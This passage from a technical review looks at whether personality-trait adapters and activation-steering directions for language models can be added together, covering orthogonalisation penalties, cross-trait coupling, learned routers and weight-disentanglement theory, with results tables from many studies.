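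Two of them were encouraging. *A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection* (2026) describes adapters that control features of lung nodules in synthetic X-rays. During training, a penalty of ‖W₁W₂ᵀ‖² discouraged two adapters from using the same input features. Simple averaging was then enough to combine two nodule features, and each could still be adjusted through its own coefficient. The researchers tested only pairs. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) introduces a similar penalty, OrthoReg, for image-recognition models, and reports that it made subtraction better at removing a chosen skill. This is relevant to traits because the shared content in personality deltas did the most visible harm during subtraction.

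Results from language models are less promising. *PermDoRA* (2026) studies combinations of adapters for areas of knowledge such as art, history and music, and finds that moving the deltas slightly closer to perpendicular did not make the combinations work better. Results from such small changes are weak evidence about fully perpendicular deltas.

The closest work on personality concerns directions in a model's activations. *The Geometry of Persona* (2025) adds a penalty that pushes the Big Five directions apart, on the assumption that traits such as neuroticism and openness should be independent. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, forcing all the trait directions to be perpendicular reduced their overlap but made steering much weaker. The researchers instead separated only the pairs with a cosine above 0.5, such as extraversion and openness at 0.68. The weaker steering suggests that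 the overlap contained part of the traits themselves. If extraverted and open speech both involve enthusiasm, removing enthusiasm from one direction to separate the two will weaken steering toward that trait.

A gentler option is to remove only what all the deltas share. If the high-extraversion delta is c + t and the low one is c − t, then half their difference is t, and the shared part drops out:

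½(δ_high − δ_low) = t

*Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* uses this kind of subtraction to define each Big Five direction as the average adapter for words at one pole of the trait minus the average for words at the other. It treats the mean of all 134 adapters as a separate "personality axis". All the adapters started from the same random initial values, which may account for some of what they share.

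One could also keep the shared part but scale it down. Wang, Zou and Li (2026), in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, split each delta into directions that all the tasks use about equally and directions that one or a few tasks dominate. They merge the common part by an ordinary method and add the rest with a separate coefficient. This improved results for 42 of 44 combinations of model and merging method. For plain summing on an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the gain was 4.0 points out of 100. Their tasks were image recognition, language understanding, code, mathematics and multilingual text, so the gain for traits is unknown.

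The ten deltas Sun and colleagues already have would be enough to try either approach without further training. If overlap causes the damage, it should be possible to add five half-differences at coefficients well above 0.4 without that damage. Trait scores might still fall, because a model that has not learned to talk as a person may show the interviewer little personality to rate. It would therefore make sense to add the shared part back once, at a coefficient of about 1, instead of five times.

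## The view that traits stay coupled even when their directions are perpendicular

Removing the overlap between two traits may not stop them moving together. The evidence for this view comes from activation steering, not from adding deltas to weights. As the model processes each token, it passes a long list of numbers, the activations, from layer to layer, and the experimenter adds a trait direction v to that list:

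h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength. The vector v is often the model's average activation when it shows the trait minus its average when it does not. A negative α pushes the model towards the opposite trait.

### What happens when the overlap is gone

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) ran the most direct test. They used BIG5-CHAT replies showing high and low levels of each Big Five trait to find one direction per trait in two chat models, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They compared six treatments of these directions. One left the directions unchanged, two reduced only the largest overlaps, and three made all five perpendicular.

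For each treatment, the team steered the model towards the high pole of a trait and then the low pole. GPT-4o-mini scored the model's interview answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. The table compares the untreated directions with those from the strictest treatment, full orthonormalisation. In each cell, the first number is the high-minus-low difference on the steered trait, and the second is the largest difference on any other trait, labelled with that trait's initial.

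| Steered trait | Llama, untreated | Llama, perpendicular | Ministral, untreated | Ministral, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 / −3.5 (N) | 2.9 / −3.0 (N) | 3.3 / 3.3 (A) | 3.1 / 2.8 (A) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 / −2.9 (N) | 2.9 / 2.6 (A) | 2.2 / −2.0 (N) | 2.4 / 2.0 (A) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 / −3.1 (N) | 3.0 / −2.5 (N) | 3.1 / 3.3 (A) | 3.3 / 3.0 (A) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 / 2.8 (C) | 3.7 / −3.1 (N) | 2.7 / −3.3 (N) | 2.8 / −2.3 (N) |
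| Neuroticism | 3.1 / −3.1 (A) | 3.2 / −3.1 (A) | 0.7 / −1.2 (E) | 0.1 / −1.1 (E) |

Steering Llama's openness changed its neuroticism more than its openness, even when the trait directions were perpendicular. On average across the five traits in both models, making the directions perpendicular did not change the effect on the steered trait and reduced the largest side effect by only about a tenth.

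In the full results for Llama, the perpendicular directions seem to move the five traits largely together. With low neuroticism counted as emotional stability, steering towards the favourable pole of one trait raised another trait in 18 of 20 cases. A single pattern of changes, repeated at different strengths, accounts for 88% of the squared effects. That share would be 20% if the five directions had equally strong and independent effects.

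Some of this pattern may arise because steering makes the writing less fluent. With the perpendicular directions, fluency scores were about 4.4 out of 5 when steering towards high openness and 2.8 when steering towards low openness. A halting reply may seem less open, less organised and more anxious to the judge, whichever direction caused it. The team reports no control using random directions of the same length, which would have shown how much of the coupling arises this way.

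Bhandari and colleagues argue that removing the overlap reduced fluency because it removed something that fluent writing needs. They compare their results with fluency scores of 5.0 and 3.8 in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, an earlier paper from the same group. But the team had also removed the largest overlaps in that earlier work, and when they applied the same kind of selective treatment in the new experiment, fluency was again about 4.4 and 2.8. Some other difference between the experiments may therefore explain part of the loss.

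The team steered one trait at a time, so the table shows how steering each trait affects the others, not whether the directions interfere when combined. It is strong evidence that the traits aren't independent, but the effects of several directions could still add. If they did, combining directions could cancel the side effects. Based on the perpendicular Llama results, raising openness by one point without changing the other traits would require steering openness at 0.7 of the tested strength, conscientiousness at 0.8, extraversion at 0.4 and neuroticism at 1.5. That is about five times as much total steering as raising openness without the corrections, and it might degrade the model's output.

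*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 workshop paper covering three model families, also finds that removing overlap between directions had a negligible effect on behaviour. Its Big Five directions were already nearly perpendicular. Their effective rank, which measures how evenly a set of directions fills the space available to it, was 97–99%, compared with 85% for an ad hoc collection of traits.

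These percentages can make directions look more independent than they are. On one common definition of effective rank, five directions with pairwise cosines of 0.3 still score about 97%. Even so, directions that close to perpendicular need only a small adjustment, so the adjustment unsurprisingly made little difference.

### Why coupling can survive

Part of the explanation is geometric. Suppose the directions for extraversion and openness have a cosine of 0.68, which puts them 47° apart. Turning each one outwards by about 21° makes them perpendicular, but each still has a cosine of 0.93 with its original direction. If enthusiasm lies midway between them, each direction's cosine with enthusiasm falls only from 0.92 to 0.71, so both would still make the model more enthusiastic.

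Suppose adding a direction v raises trait j's score by wⱼ · v, where wⱼ describes how the rest of the model turns activations into that trait. Making the directions for traits i and j perpendicular ensures that vᵢ · vⱼ = 0. But adding vᵢ leaves trait j's score unchanged only if wⱼ · vᵢ = 0, which is a different condition unless wⱼ and vⱼ point the same way.

The later layers are also nonlinear, so they can turn two perpendicular changes into similar behaviour, and they can respond differently to a second change once the first is present. *PersonaManifold* (2026) describes the activations of about 2,000 personas in three models as lying on a curved surface. Following the surface had the largest advantage over a straight line where the two paths diverged most. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours, finds that expression rises with steering strength and then falls.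 Two directions that each work well alone could, when combined, exceed the strength at which expression peaks.

A direction can also stop fitting its trait when the model's persona changes. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait directions while the model played various personas and found that the direction for a given trait, such as assertiveness, differed from one persona to another. If steering towards extraversion changes the persona enough, a conscientiousness direction extracted from the ordinary assistant may no longer be the right one.

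Traits also stay coupled because the model has learned which ones go together in people. If its training text often describes calm people as dependable, a model that starts a reply calmly will tend to continue as a dependable character would. Each word it writes becomes input for the next, so a small push on one trait in the first sentence can affect several traits by the end. The judge may likewise rate a calm reply as dependable without other evidence.

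### Steering two traits at once

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) measured interference directly. From the 53 traits they audited, they took 19 general ones, including the Big Five, sarcasm and optimism, and steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 possible pairs. They compared each trait's score (0 to 100) in a pair with its best score when steered alone.

A pair counted as constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. It counted as dominant if one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other lost more than 20, and as destructive if both lost more than 20. In the audit, 64 pairs (37%) were constructive, 67 (39%) were dominant and 40 (23%) were destructive.

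The result depended heavily on whether the model already had the trait. The team called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it, and steerable if it started lower and gained at least 10. All three pairs of natural traits were constructive. Of the 48 pairs with one natural and one steerable trait, 26 were constructive and 22 dominant. Of the 120 pairs of steerable traits, only 35 were constructive and 45 were dominant, and this group contained all the destructive pairs.

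Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors, but pairs with a natural trait are an easy test because the model shows that trait even if its direction doesn't work. The 120 steerable pairs are more informative about building a new personality, and both traits survived in only 29% of them.

That figure may be too pessimistic for moderate steering. The team added both directions at the maximum strength it had used for single traits, so some pairs may have failed because the combined steering was too strong. The 19 traits also include near-opposites, such as optimistic and somber, that no method could express fully in the same reply. Repeating the experiment at half strength would help separate overload from conflict between particular traits.

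*Creative Collision* describes mixing a direction for Steven Spielberg's optimistic storytelling with one for Martin Scorsese's darker style in a 14-billion-parameter model. Spielberg's influence suppressed Scorsese's across most of the range of mixtures. At high strengths, the mixtures were more coherent than either style alone, probably because the directions partly cancelled and left a smaller total change.

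### The evidence that directions add

Feng and colleagues argue the opposite, using ten directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each pole of each Big Five trait. They call the directions approximately perpendicular, but some cosines are large: 0.75 for calm and dependable, 0.64 for outgoing and careless, and −0.71 for calm and careless. They argue that these overlaps do no harm because the side effects are small and add predictably.

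Their best evidence is a test that added the inventive and nervous directions together. The scores run from 0 to 100, and the last row is the sum of the separate changes.

| Direction added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Expected if effects add | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |

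The match is very close, even on the untargeted trait. Cosine similarity was a poor guide to behaviour in both experiments. The nervous and careless directions have a cosine of 0.60, yet the nervous direction raised carelessness by only 7.7 points, while the careless direction raised it by 81. In Bhandari's experiment, traits whose directions had a cosine of zero still moved together strongly.

A second test held the outgoing direction at a strength of 1 and varied the compassionate direction from −1 to 2. Extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1, while agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4. Feng and colleagues present this as proof that the traits are independent, but their single-trait results suggest otherwise. Steering away from compassion lowered the agreeableness score by 19.0 points (from 90.8 to 71.8) without the outgoing direction, but by only 5.7 points (from 91.0 to 85.3) with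 it. If the two experiments scored replies the same way, as the similar starting scores suggest, the outgoing direction removed most of the effect of steering away from compassion.

Their headline result does not settle the matter because it tested one trait at a time. Steering scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark, almost the same as 9.61 for fine-tuning. In longer role-plays, where the method combined several directions, judges preferred it to the same model without steering in 73% to 91% of comparisons. An unsteered model is a weak baseline, and a prompt that describes the desired mood would be a fairer one.

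#### A linear theory

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, derive conditions under which a model can express two traits together. The main idea is easy to see with two directions of length 1 and cosine ρ. Add the first at strength 1 and the second at strength λ. The total movement along each direction is then

first trait: 1 + λρ  
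second trait: λ + ρ

Suppose a trait appears fully once its total reaches 1. If ρ is zero or positive, λ = 1 − ρ is enough for both traits. Perpendicular directions (ρ = 0) need λ = 1, and directions with a cosine of ρ = 0.5 need only λ = 0.5. If ρ is negative, any positive λ pulls the first trait below 1, and by the theorem at least one trait must fail.

That conclusion depends on keeping the first strength at 1. In the same linear approximation, giving both directions a strength of 1/(1 + ρ) brings both totals to 1. With ρ = −0.2, each would need a strength of 1.25. The correction becomes impractical as ρ approaches −1, because the required strength grows without limit and the theory covers only small changes.

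A more serious problem is the assumption that a trait's score depends only on movement along that trait's own direction. If wⱼ and vⱼ pointed the same way, as this requires, perpendicular traits could not affect each other, but Bhandari and colleagues found that they did. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that trait directions can be correlated and that shifting one may move others, but their experiments measure how stable personality scores are and do not test combinations.

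#### Training each direction with the others present

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, accept that independently trained directions interfere and try to prevent it. They train a classifier to distinguish high from low extraversion in the activations and use its weights as the first direction. They then train the next trait's classifier on a mix of ordinary activations and activations shifted along the first direction by random amounts. This trains each later direction to work whether or not the earlier ones are active.

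The team tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three targets: high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower numbers generally mean more natural writing.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Directions trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
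| Directions trained independently | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Trained in sequence, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Sequential training moved all three traits much further, did less damage to the writing, and made the directions much less correlated. Given Bhandari's results, the lower correlation is probably not the main reason for the improvement. Practice on shifted activations is a more likely one. The choice of layer also mattered, since the same method had almost no effect at random layers.

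The advantage may be smaller against stronger methods. The independent directions came from classifiers. *The Steerable Self* reports that classifier directions did not reliably steer the Big Five in small Llama models, while plain activation addition gave the most consistent results. The independent directions may therefore have been a weak baseline even before any traits interfered. Hoppe and colleagues also left this baseline out of their main plot of personality profiles, saying it made the model incoherent. The other baseline, a model trained with DPO, barely differed from the unsteered one. The team limited outputs to 20 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about longer replies.

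*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extends this idea by extracting a direction for each combination of traits directly, rather than assuming that the direction can be built from single-trait ones.

### From activations to weights

Steering adds the same vector for every input. A trait adapter adds λBAh to a layer's output, usually in many layers at once, and this term depends on the incoming activation h. An adapter could therefore raise extraversion in a chat about a party but have little effect when the request is to fix code. It could also make the traits affect one another in ways that steering does not.

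*What the adapters do to activations*, from the project that trained 134 trait adapters for a small Qwen model, has the best evidence on how system prompts and adapters compare. For each trait, the researchers ran the model on 64 questions twice, once with the trait's written description as a system prompt and once with the adapter trained on data from that description. They measured how far the prompt and the adapter each moved the model's average activations from their usual values.

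At a middle layer, adapters and prompts moved the activations about equally far (median ratio 1.01), but in only partly similar directions. An adapter's shift had an average cosine of 0.60 with the shift from its own trait's prompt and 0.34 with the shifts from other traits' prompts. The similarity across different traits shows that all the adapters and prompts partly push the model in one common direction. A trait's own adapter was the closest match to its prompt for only 43 of the 134 traits.

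Adapters seem to use much the same part of the activation space as prompts. The 40 main directions of the prompt shifts contained 64% of the variation in the adapter shifts, compared with 1.5% for 40 random directions, so it is reasonable to expect some lessons from activation steering to apply to weights.

The researchers also removed the average shift and compared which traits resembled each other. The pattern of cosines among the adapters' activation shifts correlated at 0.87 with the pattern among their weight deltas, and at 0.78 with the pattern among the prompts' shifts. So if two weight deltas are perpendicular, their effects on activations will probably be close to perpendicular too, at least after the average shift is removed. Bhandari's results suggest that this would not be enough to separate the traits in the model's behaviour.

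The particular side effects probably do not carry over from one method to another. In the Qwen retraining of the *Persona Cartography* adapters, the openness amplifier lowered conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and raised neuroticism. Bhandari's perpendicular openness direction did the opposite on all four. Across all pairs of different traits, the two sets of side effects have the same sign in only 9 of the 19 cases where the adapter had any effect, about what chance would produce. The comparison is rough because the models, judges and scales differ, but it suggests that coupling depends heavily on how one makes the direction or delta. The adapters' training descriptions included a requirement that the other four traits not vary, while the BIG5-CHAT data kept whatever associations appeared in the writing of people who scored high or low.

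None of these 134 comparisons involved two adapters at once. A useful next experiment would load two together, record the shift in activations, and compare it with the sum of the shifts each causes alone. If the shifts add but the trait scores do not, the coupling must arise in later processing or in the scoring. If the shifts don't add, the adapters are interfering inside the model. Hoppe's remedy, applied to weights, would then be to train each adapter while others are active at random strengths.

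## The view that trait combinations must be learned, not summed

Suppose someone wants an assistant that is both extraverted and conscientious, but the two adapters interfere with each other when added. One option is to leave the adapters unchanged and train either a set of coefficients for combining them or a small network, called a router, that sets the coefficients for each request. A router could make extraversion strong in small talk and weak in answers about tax. Another option is to train the adapters together from the start.

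Learned coordination works for pairs of skills such as mathematics and coding, and it gives finer control over a single trait. There is little evidence that it helps with several traits at once. P-Tailor and Fusian, two systems built for personality, were tested on only one trait at a time.

### Earlier work on controlling several attributes

Researchers ran into the same problem when trying to control several attributes of a text, such as its sentiment and topic. A common method was to train a separate prefix for each attribute. A prefix is a small set of vectors that the model attends to in every layer alongside the text. *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on restaurant reviews. With a sentiment prefix alone, 84.8% of the reviews had the requested sentiment. With a topic prefix added (American,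 Mexican or Asian food), only 47.5% did, no better than guessing between positive and negative.

The team estimated interference by comparing the model's activations under separately trained prefixes with those under prefixes trained together. The difference grew from layer to layer, and the team derived a lower bound for it that rises with the size of each prefix's effect. To reduce the interference, they moved the trained vectors out of the attention step, where they interact directly, and multiplied them by learned gates between 0 and 1. Sentiment accuracy then fell only from 95.7% to 84.8% when they added a topic. They still trained each control, including its gates, separately, so this result supports better-contained controls but doesn't show that combinations must be learned.

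*A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2022) describes another approach, which treats each sentiment, topic and toxicity attribute as a region in a shared space of texts and generates from where those regions intersect. In Huang's comparison, this method averaged 72.2% over sentiment and topic, compared with 58.3% for plain prefixes and 79.9% for the gated controls.

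Learned methods may fail on combinations missing from their training data. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, using four collections of reviews with 8 to 40 attribute combinations each. The table shows each method's average accuracy on the combinations it trained on, then on those left out. The control-code and contrastive-prefix methods learn all the attributes together, while Distributional Lens learns from texts labelled for one attribute at a time.

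| Method | One combination left out | About half left out | As many as possible left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 83.8 → 80.4 | 81.2 → 69.8 | 79.9 → 57.6 |
| Distributional Lens | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |

Learning the attributes together works well when nearly every combination is in the training data, but much less well when few are. Distributional Lens loses about 30 points even when only one combination is missing, probably because no training texts lie in the region where those attributes should intersect. Zhong and colleagues rehearsed new combinations during training, which improved accuracy on the missing ones by at most 3.64%.

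Existing personality datasets label one trait at a time. A coordinator trained on a few of the 32 Big Five combinations would be in the situation shown in the last column.

### P-Tailor: shared experts and a router

P-Tailor shares a set of low-rank adapters, called experts, among all the traits instead of giving each trait its own. In *P-React*, a revised version of the P-Tailor paper, Dan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) train 16 experts on 10,424 dialogues, about 1,042 for each pole of each Big Five trait. GPT-3.5 wrote the dialogues from sentences in student essays.

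Each of the ten poles has a trained vector pᵢ. The router is a matrix G that turns this vector into 16 weights, one per expert:

ωᵢ = softmax(pᵢG)

The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The weight change for pole i is then a mixture of the experts (leaving out a constant scaling factor):

δᵢ = ωᵢ₁B₁A₁ + ωᵢ₂B₂A₂ + … + ωᵢ,₁₆B₁₆A₁₆

When the team trained this system on the dialogues alone, the router gave almost the same mixture to every pole. They therefore added a penalty, the personality specialisation loss, which sums the inner products between the weights of different poles:

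L = L_dialogue + 0.1 × Σ ωᵢ · ωₖ (over all i ≠ k)

The inner product is 1 if two poles both put all their weight on the same expert, 1/16 if both spread it evenly, and 0 if they share no experts. With the penalty, each pole came to use one main expert, with smaller contributions from the others.

The penalty applies to the mixtures, not the experts. Two experts could learn nearly the same weight change without increasing the penalty, so P-Tailor doesn't necessarily remove the shared component that Sun and colleagues found in their deltas.

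The table gives average questionnaire scores from 1 to 5 from the original P-Tailor experiments. All the methods except the GPT-4 prompt use Llama-2-7B.

| Method | High poles | Low poles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a personality prompt | 4.58 | 1.47 |
| One adapter, with prompts to select the trait | 4.76 | 1.54 |
| A separate adapter for each pole | 4.65 | 1.36 |
| P-Tailor without the specialisation penalty | 4.88 | 1.34 |
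| P-Tailor | 4.94 | 1.23 |

P-Tailor separates the poles by about 3.7 points, compared with 3.3 for the separate adapters. Sharing experts accounts for more of this gain than the penalty does. The paper also reports that removing the router, by weighting all the experts equally and selecting traits by prompt, reduced the separation to about zero. This result is hard to interpret, because sixteen equally weighted experts of rank 16 can represent exactly the same changes as one adapter of rank 256, and the single adapter in the table did well with prompts. The scaling or the training settings may have caused the drop, rather than the loss of the router.

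Every one of these tests requested one pole of one trait. An obvious way to get two traits would be to average their expert weights, but δ is linear in those weights, so the result is

½δ₁ + ½δ₂

which is plain summing with coefficients of one half. To learn a combination properly, P-Tailor would need a new vector for it and dialogues in which a speaker shows both traits.

### Fusian: learned weights for an exact intensity

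A different problem is that a coefficient of 0.7 doesn't make a model 70% extraverted, so someone who wants exactly 70% has to search for the right setting. In *Fusian* (March 2026), Chen and Pan train a small network to find it. They use the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people by four either/or pairs, such as extraversion/introversion and thinking/feeling.

Chen and Pan start by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B towards one pole and saving the adapter after every training step. They use a 50-item questionnaire to score each saved adapter from 0 to 100% for that pole. The scores rise unevenly. In training towards high feeling, the score fell from 61% at step 3 to 51% at step 6, then reached about 96% by step 38 and 100% at step 119. Chen and Pan discard adapters from unstable stretches and keep ten that are evenly spaced by score.

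They then train a policy network by reinforcement learning. Its input is the target percentage, and its output determines how to sample ten weights w₁ to w₁₀ that are never negative and sum to 1. The fused adapter is

δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w₁₀δ₁₀

The fused model answers the questionnaire, and the reward rises steeply as its score approaches the target. The table shows each method's average distance from the target, in percentage points, and how closely its scores followed the targets, over all eight poles.

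| Method | Average error | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, better of two prompts | 15.0 | 0.35 |
| Personality vector with a scaled coefficient | 11.4 | 0.62 |
| Saved adapter with the nearest score | 10.2 | 0.69 |
| Fusian | 6.8 | 0.88 |

The personality vector here is Sun and colleagues' method. On the feeling pole, Chen and Pan also replaced the policy with simple interpolation between the two saved adapters closest to the target, and the average error doubled from 5.0 to 10.0. So an equal mix of an adapter that scores 40% and one that scores 60% may score well away from 50%, even though both come from the same training run for the same trait.

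The comparison somewhat favors Fusian, because Chen and Pan used the same questionnaire for the reward and for the final test. A fairer comparison would calibrate the baseline in a similar way, for example by scoring a single personality vector at 20 coefficients and, for each target, picking the coefficient with the closest score. This might close much of the gap on traits such as thinking, where the plain vector already had a correlation of 0.84, but it would help less on intuition, where the correlation was −0.15.

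Chen and Pan concede that Fusian controls only one dimension at a time. A Big Five version would need five target levels as input and perhaps 50 saved adapters, ten for each trait. Even with only five levels per trait, there would be 3,125 possible combinations, and the policy would have to do well on the many it was not trained on. The output would still be a weighted sum of adapters, so Fusian is an argument against simple, hand-picked coefficients rather than summing itself.

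### Learned weights against a plain average

The most direct comparison between learned and fixed weights on the same adapters comes from work on skills. Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, trained one adapter on mathematics and another on code, both for Llama-7B. They froze the two adapters and trained only their coefficients, with a separate pair for each layer l:

ΔWˡ = α₁ˡB₁A₁ + α₂ˡB₂A₂

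This took one pass over a mixture of about 5% of the data from the two training sets. The team then tested the model on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, which are easier to solve by writing a short program.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.9% |
| Code adapter | 8.0% |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.2% |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8% |
| Both adapters with learned weights | 21.1% |

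If the separate gains had added, the merged model would have solved 16.3%. It solved 4.8 points more than that, which is also interference, though helpful.

Setting every coefficient to 0.5 gave worse results than learning the coefficients, both on these problems and on questions about a *Dungeons & Dragons* manual. This is good evidence that the weights matter, but weaker evidence that they have to differ between layers. A plain average also halves the strength of both adapters, so part of the gain from learning may come from a better overall strength. The learned weights also beat TIES and DARE, but the team applied those methods to the factors A and B separately, and adding factors before multiplying them introduces unwanted cross terms.

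The fixed learned weights did better than a router that set new weights for each input, on GSM-Hard and on a biomedical reading test. They are also more practical because one can add the weighted sum of the adapters to the model and then discard the adapters.

The advantage over joint training disappeared with three adapters. The team had no natural task that needed three skills, so they trained adapters on three prompt formats of a word-counting exercise and tested on new formats. Every merging method, including the one with learned weights, did worse than a single adapter trained on all the data. The test is artificial, but the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to combine five traits.

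Traits also pose a problem for this method that skills do not. A mathematics question shows which skill is needed, so training on a mixture of mathematics and code examples can produce coefficients that use each adapter when it is useful. BIG5-CHAT pairs the same scene with an extraverted reply and with an agreeable one, and nothing in the scene indicates which to give. Coefficients trained on that mixture might produce a model that is sometimes extraverted and sometimes agreeable. Training the model to show both traits in the same reply would probably require examples that do so.

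### Combining persona adapters on request

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) come closest to a working system for several traits in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*. They trained four adapters for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each for warm, impersonal, concise and thorough personas. During training, each adapter writes a reply, and a larger model writes a critique explaining how to make it fit the persona. The adapter then learns to match the next-token probabilities that the frozen starting model produces when given the critique and the persona's description. If a reply needs no correction, the adapter isn't updated.

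A separate router reads the user's request and selects at most one adapter from each opposing pair. If it selects one from both pairs, say warm and concise, the system adds all four adapters with fixed coefficients. For each pair, these are

selected persona: ¼ + λ/2  
opposite persona: ¼ − λ/2

The team uses validation data to choose the strength λ for each combination. With λ = 1 for both pairs, the sum is 0.75 warm − 0.25 impersonal + 0.75 concise − 0.25 thorough.

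These coefficients handle the shared component neatly. If opposite adapters again consist of the shared part c plus or minus a trait part (t for warmth, u for brevity), the sum is

c + t + u

Both trait parts appear at full strength, and the shared part appears once. Adding the warm and concise adapters directly would give 2c + t + u. Raising λ strengthens the traits without adding more of c. The same coefficients might suit the deltas of Sun and colleagues. The shared part may differ between the two pairs, in which case the sum contains the average of the two versions.

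Shen and colleagues report that, for selected pairs, the combinations fitted users' preferences better than either adapter alone, according to a model acting as judge. That baseline is easy to beat, since a single adapter covers only half of what the user asked for. Warmth and brevity are also fairly compatible, although warm replies tend to run longer, so an extraverted but anxious assistant would be a harder test.

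In a second experiment, on tutoring, the router chose between an adapter that explains directly and one that guides the student with questions, and it could switch after each student reply. The adapters can't interfere with each other because only one is active at a time. Switching suits teaching styles, which can alternate, but a personality usually has to show several traits in the same sentence.

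Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trait Activation in Silicon*, use a trained module to adjust two-way trait adapters to the situation, so that a character might be composed at work and anxious in a quarrel. They report that their system was better at both staying in character and adapting than other methods, which failed to coordinate several traits under pressure. A plain sum has no separate mechanism for adjusting traits to the situation, though each adapter's effect already varies somewhat with the input.

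### Whether the extra training is worth it

The compute required depends on what one trains. Learning fixed coefficients takes little compute and still produces a single merged model. P-Tailor and Fusian use routing, but they can also produce a single merged model because their routing weights depend on the requested trait or intensity and not on the text, so one can compute the mixture once and store it.

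A router that responds to each request is more of a burden. All the adapters have to stay available while the model runs, and a wrong selection gives the user the wrong personality. Safety testing is also harder because it has to cover every mixture the router might choose. Two pairs of personas give only four combinations of two, while the Big Five give 40, plus 32 full profiles, and each of these might need its own adapter strengths.

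People who favour summing can reply that it needs no training for a new combination, only the simple arithmetic of *Persona Cartography*. This is a strong point, because some learned methods did badly on combinations they had not been trained on. But someone who sums still has to measure whether the combined model shows the traits, and that is a large part of the work. Once the scores for a few dozen mixtures exist, adjusting the coefficients to fit them takes little extra effort.

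As a middle course, Hoppe and colleagues trained each steering direction with the earlier ones active. Users can then set new profiles by changing only the coefficients, so training is needed once per trait instead of once per combination.

No published experiment seems to compare learned and plain sums of several trait adapters on the same model. The ten adapters from *Persona Cartography* would be enough to run one. A researcher could fit a rule for choosing coefficients on 16 of the 32 profiles, then compare it with equal coefficients on the other 16 at the same total strength. If the learned rule did better only on the profiles used to fit it, the case for learning combinations would be much weaker.

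## When adding weight changes adds behaviours

Adding two deltas adds their weight changes exactly, but their behaviours may not add, because the model turns weights into output through many nonlinear layers. The same issue applies to learned mixtures, which are usually still weighted sums of adapters. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) provides the main theory, based on image-recognition skills. Personality breaks one of the theory's assumptions, so the theory needs some changes before it applies to traits.

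### Weight disentanglement

Suppose each delta δₜ belongs to a task with its own set of inputs Dₜ, such as photographs of traffic signs, and no two sets overlap. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on an input x. The model is weight-disentangled if

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁δ₁ + … + λₙδₙ) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; λ₁δ₁) + … + gₙ(x; λₙδₙ)

where each gₜ is zero outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero inside all of the sets. Each gₜ can depend on its own delta in any way, but not on the other deltas. Because the sets don't overlap, at most one term is non-zero for any input. On a traffic sign, the combined model must therefore behave exactly like the model with only the traffic-sign delta. On a photograph that belongs to none of the tasks, it must behave exactly like the starting model.

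Real models meet this condition only approximately. For two deltas, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the shortfall with the disentanglement error:

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = E₁[dist(f(x; θ₀ + λ₁δ₁), f(x; θ₀ + λ₁δ₁ + λ₂δ₂))] + E₂[dist(f(x; θ₀ + λ₂δ₂), f(x; θ₀ + λ₁δ₁ + λ₂δ₂))]

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the inputs of tasks 1 and 2, and dist is any measure of how far apart two outputs are. For image recognition, the team set dist to 1 if the two models chose different labels and 0 if they agreed. An error of 0.1 could mean that adding the second delta changes 10% of the labels on the first task, while adding the first delta changes none on the second task. The error compares models with each other, not with the right answers, so a perfectly disentangled model can still perform badly on both tasks.

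The team calculated the error for several pairs of tasks at 400 combinations of coefficients between −3 and 3. The error was small near the starting weights and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the common experience that sums work best with coefficients below 1.

### Why linearity is not enough

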